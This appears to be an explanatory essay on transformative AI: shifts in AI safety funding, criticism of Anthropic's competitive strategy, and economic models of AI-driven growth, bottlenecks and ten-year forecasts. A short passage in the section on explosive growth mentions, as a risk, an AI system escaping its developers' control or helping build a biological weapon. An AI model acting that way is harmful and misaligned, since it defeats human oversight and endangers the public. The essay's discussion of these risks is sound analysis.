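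The person who leads this grantmaking at Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons for moving quickly. The first is that many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within a few years. The leader's own timelines have shortened too, largely because of rapid progress, coding agents and AI companies' revenue. The second is that Coefficient Giving expects other donors to bring new money into the field, though it does not know how much or when. Organisations take time to hire and plan, so a grant now should help them use later donations well. This second reason does not depend on transformative AI arriving soon, and it has also led Coefficient Giving to give more to global health and farm animal welfare.

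Coefficient Giving thinks most of its AI work would be worth doing even if transformative AI is a long way off. Most of its AI teams cover a theme and hedge across possible arrival dates. But in 2025 Claire Zabel launched a team at the organisation to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years.

Grants have become larger and faster. The biggest AI safety grant so far is 160 million dollars for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, is due to get more than 70 million dollars over two years. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman wants to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, and the funder approved an initial 10 million dollars for him 12 days after their first conversation.

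Moving quickly makes sense if little time is left, but it leaves less time to find out whether a project is likely to work. These figures show how much the funder is spending and how many opportunities it thinks it has found, but not how much the spending has reduced any risk.

### From the long-term future to transformative AI

The Long-Term Future Fund, a much smaller funder, closed in 2026. Since 2017 it had made over 820 grants, averaging about 43,000 dollars. They totalled just under 35 million dollars, less than a quarter of the Resolution grant. EA Funds, which ran it, has opened a Transformative AI Fund with a new team. The new fund will mostly make grants below 150,000 dollars to people and organisations starting new projects in AI safety and governance.

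The change of name from "long-term future" to "transformative AI" suggests a different reason to donate. Donors no longer have to care about people who may live thousands of years from now, but they do have to accept a claim about a technology that may affect them personally. The new fund is also narrower, supporting work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI.

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the leader of the departing managers explains that they had other valuable things to do, that many more funders now make grants in AI safety, and that some of their favourite grants had created legal difficulties for the organisation that housed the fund. The managers did not say that they had changed their minds about the far future. The name changed mainly because the old fund's reputation reflected the judgement of particular people, and the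 new team had not yet earned that reputation. Giving What We Can takes the same view in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* and does not rely on its evaluation of the old fund when judging the new one.

The difference in scope appears only in a footnote, according to which the old fund already focused mostly on AI risk in practice. So the new name mostly describes what the grantmakers were already doing. About $2.8 million of the old fund's remaining money is going to existing applicants and longtermist projects, and about $0.9 million to the new fund. The new name is weak evidence that the grantmakers have given up longtermism, though it lets them appeal to donors who never held that view.

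### A company's mission

Anthropic has put the term into its statement of purpose. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith with contributions from Karnofsky, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It states the company's mission as "to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI".

Anthropic believes that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, and it is building that technology. Askell and Carlsmith call this "a calculated bet". They argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers focused on safety to be among those with the most capable models than to leave that position to developers who care less about safety. They also say that commercial success is central to the company's mission, because it pays for research on the most advanced models and gives the company more influence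 over policy and industry norms. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes the influence it hopes for as a "race to the top", in which developers have to compete on safety.

The bet succeeds only if the company is more careful than the rivals it displaces and doesn't make everyone else hurry too much. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if an ordinary developer leads and 6 percent if a careful one does. If a careful company joins the race and has a one in four chance of leading, the overall risk falls from 10 to 9 percent. But if the extra competition raises both risks by more than a ninth of their value, joining does more harm than good. The benefit is larger if rivals copy the careful company's precautions.

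### Does the idea excuse a race?

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published an open letter against Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before the company first sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI (AI that does the work of building better AI), "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its own safety pledges.

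Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports more specific charges from the organisers, who say that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that in February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories include safety researchers, critics of the whole safety movement such as Torres, and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Such a mixed group can agree that a company is untrustworthy without agreeing on what it should do instead.

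Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create deep learning, had appealed to employees directly a month earlier. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) describes two beliefs that keep the race going. One is that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China. The other, held within each American company, is that it must get there before the others because only it will use the technology morally. He rejects both because he thinks no country or company is ready to build such AI safely. He also thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with getting the next model ready to sell.

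He also quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic and described "almost resignation" among colleagues who accepted that the race was happening and tried only to make their own part of it safe. If many capable people work at the frontier because they think nobody can stop the race, their work helps make it harder to stop.

Bengio admits that people have real reasons to stay at AI companies, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He is also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design, and says that Canada and Germany have committed more than 200 million dollars to its work. So he accepts safety-minded people building advanced AI, but objects to their doing it inside companies that answer to shareholders.

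In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) also blames competition. He thinks it pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging, and that Anthropic avoided the worst recent incidents partly by luck.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, replies for Anthropic that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or simply leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He says Anthropic has tried to find a middle way, but that progress since the summer of 2026 has convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the danger depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems, and on whether they hold a system back when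 something looks wrong, so it is not a fixed probability. The November essay lists voluntary steps by Anthropic and proposes principles for legislation. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training.

Anthropic defended ending its unilateral pause commitments in a similar way. It argued that pausing while "less careful actors plowed ahead" could leave the world less safe, according to FoxxeLabs' *AI Safety Alliance Fractures as Companies Abandon Safety Commitments Under Competitive Pressure*.

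That reply follows from the original bet, and it shows why critics find the bet alarming. If a careful company at the frontier is better than a careless one, this stays true as the technology becomes more dangerous. The careful company therefore has no reason to stop alone unless it thinks its own systems are more likely to cause a catastrophe than its rivals' would be. Anthropic's filing for the share sale is consistent with this reasoning. As Mowshowitz (2026) interprets it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company will bring in outside evaluators by itself but will slow down only if the whole industry does. On his reading, self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic also told investors in the filing that its technology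 could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Anthropic's initial public offering raised more than 81 billion dollars, the most of any such offering, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, so he is not a neutral observer, but the offering gives the company many new shareholders who will expect a return.

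Evidence for a race to the top on safety is mixed. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran more kinds of tests and worked with a range of outside testers, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. This looks like some competition on safety, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades. Companies can also copy one another in dropping restrictions. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually abandoned their bans on military uses since 2024.

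### How economists adopted the term

Economists have adopted the term "transformative AI", but not the whole argument for safety. In September 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, published *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. It contains 16 studies from a conference the editors held a year earlier. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the first volume of Stanford's Digitalist Papers, in 2024, had 12 essays on AI and democracy, and the second had 21 on the economics of transformative AI.

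The bureau published an earlier volume on the economics of AI in 2019, based on a 2017 conference. Agrawal and colleagues say it dealt mainly with narrow systems that were good at specific tasks. The new studies show what economists think transformative AI would do if it came. They assume its arrival, so they aren't evidence that economists expect it. The editors consider its effects worth studying even though its probability is uncertain.

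Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) also have different priorities from Open Philanthropy's in 2016. Their *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* lists safety risks as one of nine "Grand Challenges", alongside others such as income distribution, decision-making power and human wellbeing. Job loss, which Karnofsky thought less urgent than misuse and accidents, is one of the volume's main topics. One study finds that 7.2 million American workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are among the most exposed to AI and the least able to adapt. Another considers how governments could raise money if wages fell too low to tax.

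The last study, by the economist Chad Jones, comes closest to the case for safety work. He uses the value people place on reducing their own risk of death to calculate how much a society should spend on reducing existential risk from AI. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the answer is probably more than 1 percent of GDP a year, with baseline estimates around 16 percent. One percent of American output is roughly 300 billion dollars, about 300 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Like Shulman and Thornley in their case for government spending, Jones does not rely on the far future, but he has to assume how much danger each dollar removes.

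### Did a few funders shape the field's assumptions?

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how the AI safety community came to share a set of beliefs. An epistemic culture consists of the habits and institutions through which a group decides what counts as knowledge. The paper traces three ideas (effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety) and describes four ways the community developed them and passed them on: online community-building (including career advice and web forums), forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

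None of these is unusual by itself, since every academic field has journals and prizes. The worry is that the same few donors may pay for several of them at once. A student might read about the risk on a forum, take advice from a careers organisation, win a prize and then get a grant, without meeting anyone who doubts the premises. Ahmed has since put the point more strongly. The description of her interview on *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* says the field keeps itself going by reproducing its own urgency, much of it rooted in American fear of China.

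There is clear evidence that funding is concentrated. *EA Funds organisational update* disclosed that Open Philanthropy had recently supplied a substantial part of the Long-Term Future Fund's budget and all of EA Funds' operating costs, and that the fund's chair, Asya Bergal, also worked at Open Philanthropy. A researcher turned down by one funder could therefore find that the other relied on some of the same people and money.

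Forecasting raises a similar problem, because a funder that acts on short timelines also pays for some of the evidence about them. Open Philanthropy employed Cotra when she made her 2020 forecast. Epoch AI, which supplies much of the public data on AI progress, is getting 68 million dollars from Coefficient Giving over three years, more than double the funder's support over the previous four.

That does not make the evidence wrong, and anyone can check the community's past forecasts. If its members had simply talked each other into a panic, they should have expected AI's abilities to arrive much sooner than they did, but most of their forecasts have been too cautious. This record gives less support to their forecasts about catastrophe and the economy.

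The money has not produced complete agreement either. Irving, whose organisation received the 160 million dollars, signed the statement against Anthropic, whose purpose comes closest to the funder's language. Grants may influence researchers' choice of questions more than their conclusions.

Researchers also had reasons to build their own institutions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes people worried about existential risk as having escaped academia's baggage, but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. Outside review may have suffered, but universities were neglecting these risks in 2016, and waiting for universities to study them would probably have meant less research.

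The number of funders is growing. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers are sending some of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors choose which evaluators to trust and share the cost of projects they all like. Its first round was due to distribute $15–25 million. One of its donors is Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune has long been the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, so the new platform is not fully independent of the old funder. A reader of the closure announcement noted that the field is so small that many recipients are friends or former colleagues of the people awarding the money.

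The expected surge in donations could also create a conflict of interest, because much of the money would come from employees of AI companies. These donors may know more about the technology than anyone else, but their wealth will have come from the companies that safety organisations need to criticise.

### What would have happened anyway?

AI's commercial success can't explain some of these changes, because they came too early. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016 and the Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017, several years before ChatGPT. Without the idea of transformative AI, or a very similar one, those funders would have had little reason to start.

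The recent growth is different because AI's capabilities were more persuasive than the argument alone. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments are on course to be about six times as large in 2026 as in 2024, and it attributes much of the urgency to visible developments such as coding agents and AI companies' revenue. Bengio had heard colleagues' warnings for years but played them down until ChatGPT appeared. But progress in AI did not determine where the money went. A foundation impressed by the same products could have funded worker retraining or AI in schools. The older idea gave funders a reason to choose alignment research, and after ten years of grants there were organisations they could fund.

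Economists would almost certainly be studying AI even without the term "transformative AI", as their 2017 conference shows. The term changed the question they were asked to study, which now starts from the assumption that machines match the best human minds.

The idea's effect on the speed of AI development is the hardest to judge. *Anthropic’s leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an openly one-sided post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety-minded researchers brought powerful AI closer, first by rapidly scaling up OpenAI's GPT models and then by starting a competitor. It claims that no safety research they did could make up for the lost time. Critics can answer that other companies also had the money and talent to build large models, and would have done so a little later.

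That answer is a weaker defence of Anthropic than it seems. If many others would have built the same technology at nearly the same time, the company did little to speed it up, but its precautions also protect the world less unless rivals or governments adopt them. If the company has changed the industry's practices, it may also have changed the pace of development.

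## What would AI have to do to speed up growth as the industrial revolution did?

The industrial revolution raised worldwide economic growth from near zero to a little over 2 percent a year, according to Trammell and Korinek's survey of economic models, *Economic growth under transformative AI* (revised 2026). No later invention has had that effect in the United States, where income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that includes the arrival of electric light, aircraft, antibiotics and the internet. These inventions may have kept growth from slowing, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests. AI could therefore matter as much as electricity and still leave growth at about its current rate.

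The economist Chad Jones thinks that automating intelligence could make growth accelerate (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026). Earlier machines took over some of the work of research but people still had to do the rest, whereas AI might do all of it.

Forecasters usually use "explosive growth" to mean that the world economy grows by about 30 percent a year or more, while theorists use it to mean that the growth rate keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek distinguish a "Type I" explosion, in which growth speeds up without limit, from a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite by a particular date. Output can't really become infinite, so a Type II result means that growth would accelerate until something missing from the model stopped it. Standard models also allow milder outcomes, including a single permanent rise in the growth rate, like that of the industrial revolution, and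 even a fall in the growth rate.

### The feedback between ideas and output

In standard growth theory, living standards rise over the long run because people have new ideas, such as a better seed, a faster chip or a more efficient way to run a factory. Economists describe the production of ideas with an equation:

new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^ϕ

Q is the stock of existing ideas, R is the amount of research, and q is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent ϕ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect new ones. A positive ϕ means that they help, and a negative ϕ means that the easy ideas have gone and the rest are harder to find. Dividing both sides by Q gives the growth rate:

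growth rate of ideas = q × R^λ / Q^(1−ϕ)

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, take λ = 1 and ϕ = −2 from earlier research. With these values, each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research (2³) to keep ideas growing at the same rate.

While people do the research, R cannot grow much faster than the population for long. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* describes labour as probably the only key input that cannot easily expand along with the economy. A richer country can build more factories, but it can't produce more adults in the same way. If machines do the research, extra output can buy more research, which leads to more ideas and then more output.

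This feedback does not guarantee acceleration, because ideas also become harder to find. Suppose machines do all the research and a fixed share of output pays for it. With Jones and Tonetti's values for λ and ϕ, the result depends on how much output rises when the stock of ideas doubles:

- If output rises fourfold, research also rises fourfold, which is only half of what is needed. Each doubling of ideas takes twice as long as the one before, and growth fades.
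- If output rises eightfold, research exactly keeps up and growth is steady.
- If output rises 16-fold, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes ten years, the next takes five, then two and a half, and an infinite number of doublings would fit into 20 years.

In symbols, if output is proportional to Q^θ, growth accelerates when λθ/(1 − ϕ) is greater than 1.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) brought AI into this kind of theory by treating it as the latest stage in more than 200 years of automation. In a later version of the paper, according to Jones and Tonetti, explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, but bottlenecks may prevent it. The 2020 version of Trammell and Korinek's survey and a 2021 report by Tom Davidson drew attention to the same possibility.

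Davidson has since worked out the conditions more exactly with three economists in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). They model several research sectors in which progress in one speeds up research in the others, as better chips help people write better software. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither is strong enough alone. Their simulation assumes that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors from the start, and output becomes infinite within six years.

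### How one slow task limits the rest

The main objection is that research and production both need many different kinds of work, and AI may not improve all of them. Suppose output depends equally on design and construction, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. If A is the amount of design and B the amount of construction, a simple way to represent this is the harmonic mean:

output = 2AB/(A + B)

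If A and B are both 1, output is 1. If AI makes design ten times as productive, output rises to 1.82, which is already most of the possible gain. Making design a thousand times as productive raises output to 1.998, and even infinitely productive design would raise it only to 2, because there would be far more plans than anyone could build.

Economists call tasks that hold back the others bottlenecks or "weak links". Jones and Tonetti give a more general formula for what happens when AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes:

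new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of total spending that goes to the automated tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Both are one half in the example of design and construction, so output doubles. The table shows how many times larger the economy would become in three cases. The results for software and cognitive work come from Jones and Tonetti, and the last column applies their formula to half of all spending.

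| Elasticity of substitution | Software (2 percent of output) | Cognitive work (a third of output) | Half of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.38 | 8 |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

AI could write unlimited free software and still raise output by only about 2 percent. Automating all cognitive work would raise it more, but at Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, the gain would be a one-time increase of about 19 percent, roughly equal to nine years of ordinary growth.

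The history of computing is consistent with this. Jones points out that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Research has bottlenecks too. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of a laboratory where each new paper requires someone to summarise the literature and someone to pipette fluids. If AI does only the summarising, the pace of discovery soon depends on the pipetting and on how long an ethics board takes to approve the experiment. The essay quotes Aghion and his co-authors' conclusion that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". A shortage of computing power for experiments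 could also hold back AI research.

### The difference between most tasks and all tasks

If robots can do the construction as well, any extra output can pay for more machines to do both jobs, so A and B rise together and the ceiling at 2 disappears. Automating every task therefore removes a limit that remains when nearly every task is automated.

Jones and Tonetti illustrate this with an economy in which machines become infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks but can never do the other 5 percent. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises to about 3.6 times its old level. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. Their examples of work that people will probably do for decades include running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through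 a confused night. If machines eventually take over the remaining tasks too, growth explodes.

They also consider a middle case, where people's share of tasks keeps shrinking towards zero without reaching it. Whether growth explodes then depends on how fast the share shrinks. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number, Φ, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. From their data they get approximately

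Φ = (0.5 + 1.43x)/3

where x is the percentage by which people's share of tasks falls each year. In American private business since 1950, x has been about 1.7, which puts Φ just below 1. In the computer industry x is about 4, and Φ is about 2. The dividing line is at an x of 1.75, so on these figures the American economy is already very close to it, and even a small lasting increase in the pace of automation would be enough to cross it.

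Crossing it would produce an explosion only after decades. If the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry, income in the model would become infinite around 2060, about 40 years after the simulation starts. If automation continued at its historical pace, growth would take until 2075 to reach 2.5 percent. In both cases, the tasks not yet automated hold the economy back for decades.

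Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that automation will come much sooner than Jones allows. Engineers used to have to invent a new machine for each task, but a sufficiently general AI system could learn many of the remaining tasks itself, including how to design robots for the physical ones. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough. This is a good reason not to assume that automation will continue at its past pace, but it doesn't show that the last few tasks will be easy to automate.

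Removing one bottleneck may also expose another. Korinek compares the present with the centuries before the industrial revolution, when land was the critical bottleneck and the supply of workers could grow. Later, labour became the scarce input. Growiec and colleagues expect that once AI can do all essential cognitive work, the slowest-growing input will be physical equipment such as computers and robots. People or machines can build more of this equipment, so growth could continue, but only as fast as they can build it. Land and natural resources are harder to expand. If production requires them, their scarcity could eventually stop explosive growth even in a fully automated economy.

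### Who would buy the output?

Economists have recently suggested another limit, which is that companies might not find it worthwhile to automate the next task even if AI could do it. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper that the Bank for International Settlements published in October, argues that automation on a transformative scale would raise the share of output that goes to investment. The consumer market would then shrink relative to the economy, and innovation in AI might no longer earn enough to pay for itself. The bank, which serves the world's central banks, had already described this mechanism in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (BIS, 2026), using a model with two types of household that spend different shares of any extra income.

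The argument starts from the premise that workers spend most of what they earn, while owners of capital save more. As machines replace workers, income shifts to owners and consumption falls as a share of output. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which households consume 70. If automation cuts consumption to 35 percent of output, output has to double before households consume 70 units again. A company that expects this may decide against automating the next task. Productivity then stalls because too few people can afford the extra goods, even though the technology to make them exists.

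The limit does not apply if output grows faster than the consumer share falls. In the example, if the same automation triples output, households consume 105 units and companies have a larger market than before. The falling share therefore threatens growth most when automation displaces many workers but adds little to productivity.

The Substack author aleximas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, worked through several models of this kind. Growth turned negative only under assumptions that were probably too extreme, but lost wages could plausibly push it towards the lower end of current forecasts. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find that automation could cause a slump by reducing workers' share of income. They also find that looser monetary policy could turn the slump into a boom, but might worsen the trade-off between inflation and jobs.

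Lower interest rates are a better remedy for a temporary slump than for a permanent change in who receives income. Redistribution would address that change more directly. To reduce inequality, Growiec and colleagues recommend a basic income financed by taxes on capital, or shares in capital for everyone. Both would also give money to people likely to spend it. The demand limit therefore depends partly on policy, unlike a shortage of land.

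### The numbers that would settle the dispute

Better forecasts of AI's abilities would not be enough to end the disagreement. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to their views on bottlenecks. Economists have not measured any of the relevant quantities well for an economy with advanced AI.

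The results in the table above depend most on the elasticity of substitution. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour, and use 0.3 for tasks. This suggests that the true figure is well below 1, in which case automating only some tasks cannot produce infinite output. But the effect still varies widely below 1. Automating all cognitive work would enlarge the economy by 14 percent at an elasticity of 0.25 and more than triple it at 0.75. The estimates also come from an economy in which people had few ways to reorganise production around unlimited, cheap cognitive work.

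The pace of automation is even less certain. Jones and Tonetti find that American private business would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 if companies had automated no new tasks in that time. This supports their view that automating more tasks matters more than improving machines at the tasks they already do. But to find out which tasks companies had automated and when, they asked ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". They calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. Nobody knows what share of tasks, if any, will always need people.

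Researchers have better evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, and they base the value of −2 for ϕ on it. That evidence covers research by people across the whole economy, though, and AI software may follow a different pattern. Davidson and colleagues calibrate their simulation to recent trends in AI progress, which is one reason their explosion comes so much sooner than Jones and Tonetti's. These trends are more relevant to AI than the economy-wide evidence, but they cover only a few years.

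Very little is known about λ when the number of researchers is very large. Most models assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up discovery by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because extra researchers help only if a project can be split into useful parts that they can work on at the same time. A billion AI researchers might spend much of their time waiting for the same experiment. The article still concludes that automating research would probably lead to a technological explosion.

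How far demand limits growth depends mainly on how much of any extra income different households spend and how much income shifts from workers to owners. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023. This rise is consistent with the argument, but most of it came before modern AI, and it does not show that companies are short of customers.

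Because so much is unknown, these models can show what is possible under given assumptions, but they can't be used to predict when it will happen. Trammell and Korinek surveyed a range of possibilities and deliberately made no forecast. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) assumed three different paths for AI's abilities and calculated growth up to 2030 under each. Even Jones and Tonetti's date of 2060 comes from applying the computer industry's record to everything. Slow adoption by institutions could delay any of these outcomes. Epoch AI's review of the arguments put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but this estimate was the reviewers' judgement and did not come from a model.

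### Does the case for safety depend on explosive growth?

An AI system could help someone build a biological weapon, or escape its developers' control, even if the economy kept growing at only 2 percent a year. Jones thinks bottlenecks may make some risks arrive sooner than the benefits. An economy gains little until nearly all its weak links improve, but breaking one link can do great damage. Someone could use an AI system that was superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

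Jones's calculation of safety spending, mentioned in the previous section, does not use a growth forecast either. In slides for a February 2026 talk, he starts from the 10 million dollar value that American policymakers place on preventing one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, more than a year's output per person. If the risk is spread over 20 years, it would be worthwhile to spend about 5 percent of each year's output to remove it, though this simple version ignores how well the spending works.

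The feedback loop that matters most for safety is also narrower than the one that matters for growth. If AI systems took over AI research, their abilities might improve very quickly even while a shortage of builders, nurses and electricians kept the rest of the economy growing slowly. A lack of computing power could limit this improvement, but slow growth in sectors such as childcare could not. Evidence that total output will grow slowly is therefore only weak evidence that AI will improve slowly.

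Explosive growth would still make the problem harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry about having to make a century of decisions in a few years depends on research speeding up across many fields, and strong bottlenecks would give governments more time. If AI adds little to growth for decades, delaying it for a year or two to make it safer also sacrifices less income. But Conversable Economist raises the possibility that AI-based medical research could give people alive today several more decades of healthy life, and for someone who is already ill, a two-year delay could be very harmful.

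## How much economic change is expected in the next ten years?

Growth theory allows almost any outcome in the long run, so economists usually forecast the next decade by estimating which tasks AI can do and how much it saves on each. Even so, in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, forecasts of how much AI would add to annual growth ranged from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

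### One formula, two answers

Suppose a task accounts for 4 percent of all costs in the economy, and AI makes it a quarter cheaper. The same output now costs about 1 percent less to produce, so total factor productivity rises by about 1 percent. Adding up the savings on every task that AI affects gives a formula with four inputs:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of costs

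Two 2024 papers, one by the Nobel laureate in economics Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, used this formula and reached answers that differ by a factor of ten. The inputs below come from MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The last column shows what Acemoglu's ten-year total would have been if he had used Aghion and Bunel's value for that input alone.

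| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's total with only this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |

Acemoglu's inputs give 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, a gain of at most about 0.66 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel's give 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068, or 6.8 percent. The largest difference is in the share of exposed tasks, which alone triples the result and accounts for about half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from smaller differences in the other inputs, which multiply together.

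Both papers are now mainly of historical interest because their inputs predate AI systems that can work alone for hours at a time. Korinek and colleagues estimated similar inputs for mid-2026 in a model published that September. They estimated that AI affects 14 percent of tasks, based on how people use Anthropic's Claude models at work, and assumed that it does about 10 percent of the work on those tasks. Trials and data from leading firms suggest that AI lowers the cost of that work by roughly 26 to 36 percent.

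With these figures and a labour share of 60 percent, the formula gives a productivity gain of about 0.2 to 0.3 percent so far. That is already between a third and a half of what Acemoglu expected in ten years. The true figure could well be higher, since Korinek and colleagues give half weight to tasks where AI only assists and ignore tasks where people rarely use it. Todd's estimate that workers used AI in 5.7 percent of tasks would imply a gain of about 1 percent, though AI probably saves less on tasks where it helps only a little.

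Acemoglu's estimate that AI could do 20 percent of work within ten years now looks too low, and Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent looks more reasonable. His caution about how much of that work firms would hand over to AI has held up better so far. According to Fortune (2026), he said in August that AI still needs "a lot of detailed babysitting" and that there is little evidence of wide adoption outside coding.

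### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues' paper goes further than the formula by using a model of the whole American economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Anthropic's economics team built the model. The company has an interest in people believing that AI will matter a great deal. But the paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, and outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft, though they were not asked to endorse it.

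The model turns automation into output, wages and unemployment in five steps:

1. Each scenario assumes how many tasks AI can do, how often firms use it for them and how much it saves. Together these determine the productivity gain, much as in the formula above.
2. AI does some of this work alone and helps a person with the rest. Where it works alone, the money that paid a worker goes to the owners of capital, such as computers.
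3. Capital becomes more profitable, so people build more of it. Output therefore rises by more than the productivity gain alone.
4. Firms need fewer people in "cognitive" occupations, which are management, professional, sales and office jobs and employ 62 percent of American workers. Wages there adjust slowly, so firms lay some people off.
5. Those workers look for jobs in other occupations, such as construction, where demand is growing. Changing occupation takes time, and unemployment rises in the meantime.

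The table gives the main assumptions and results for the start of 2030. Without AI, the model economy would grow by 2 percent a year and have 3.8 percent unemployment.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI does or helps with | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
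| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Share of income that goes to labour | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

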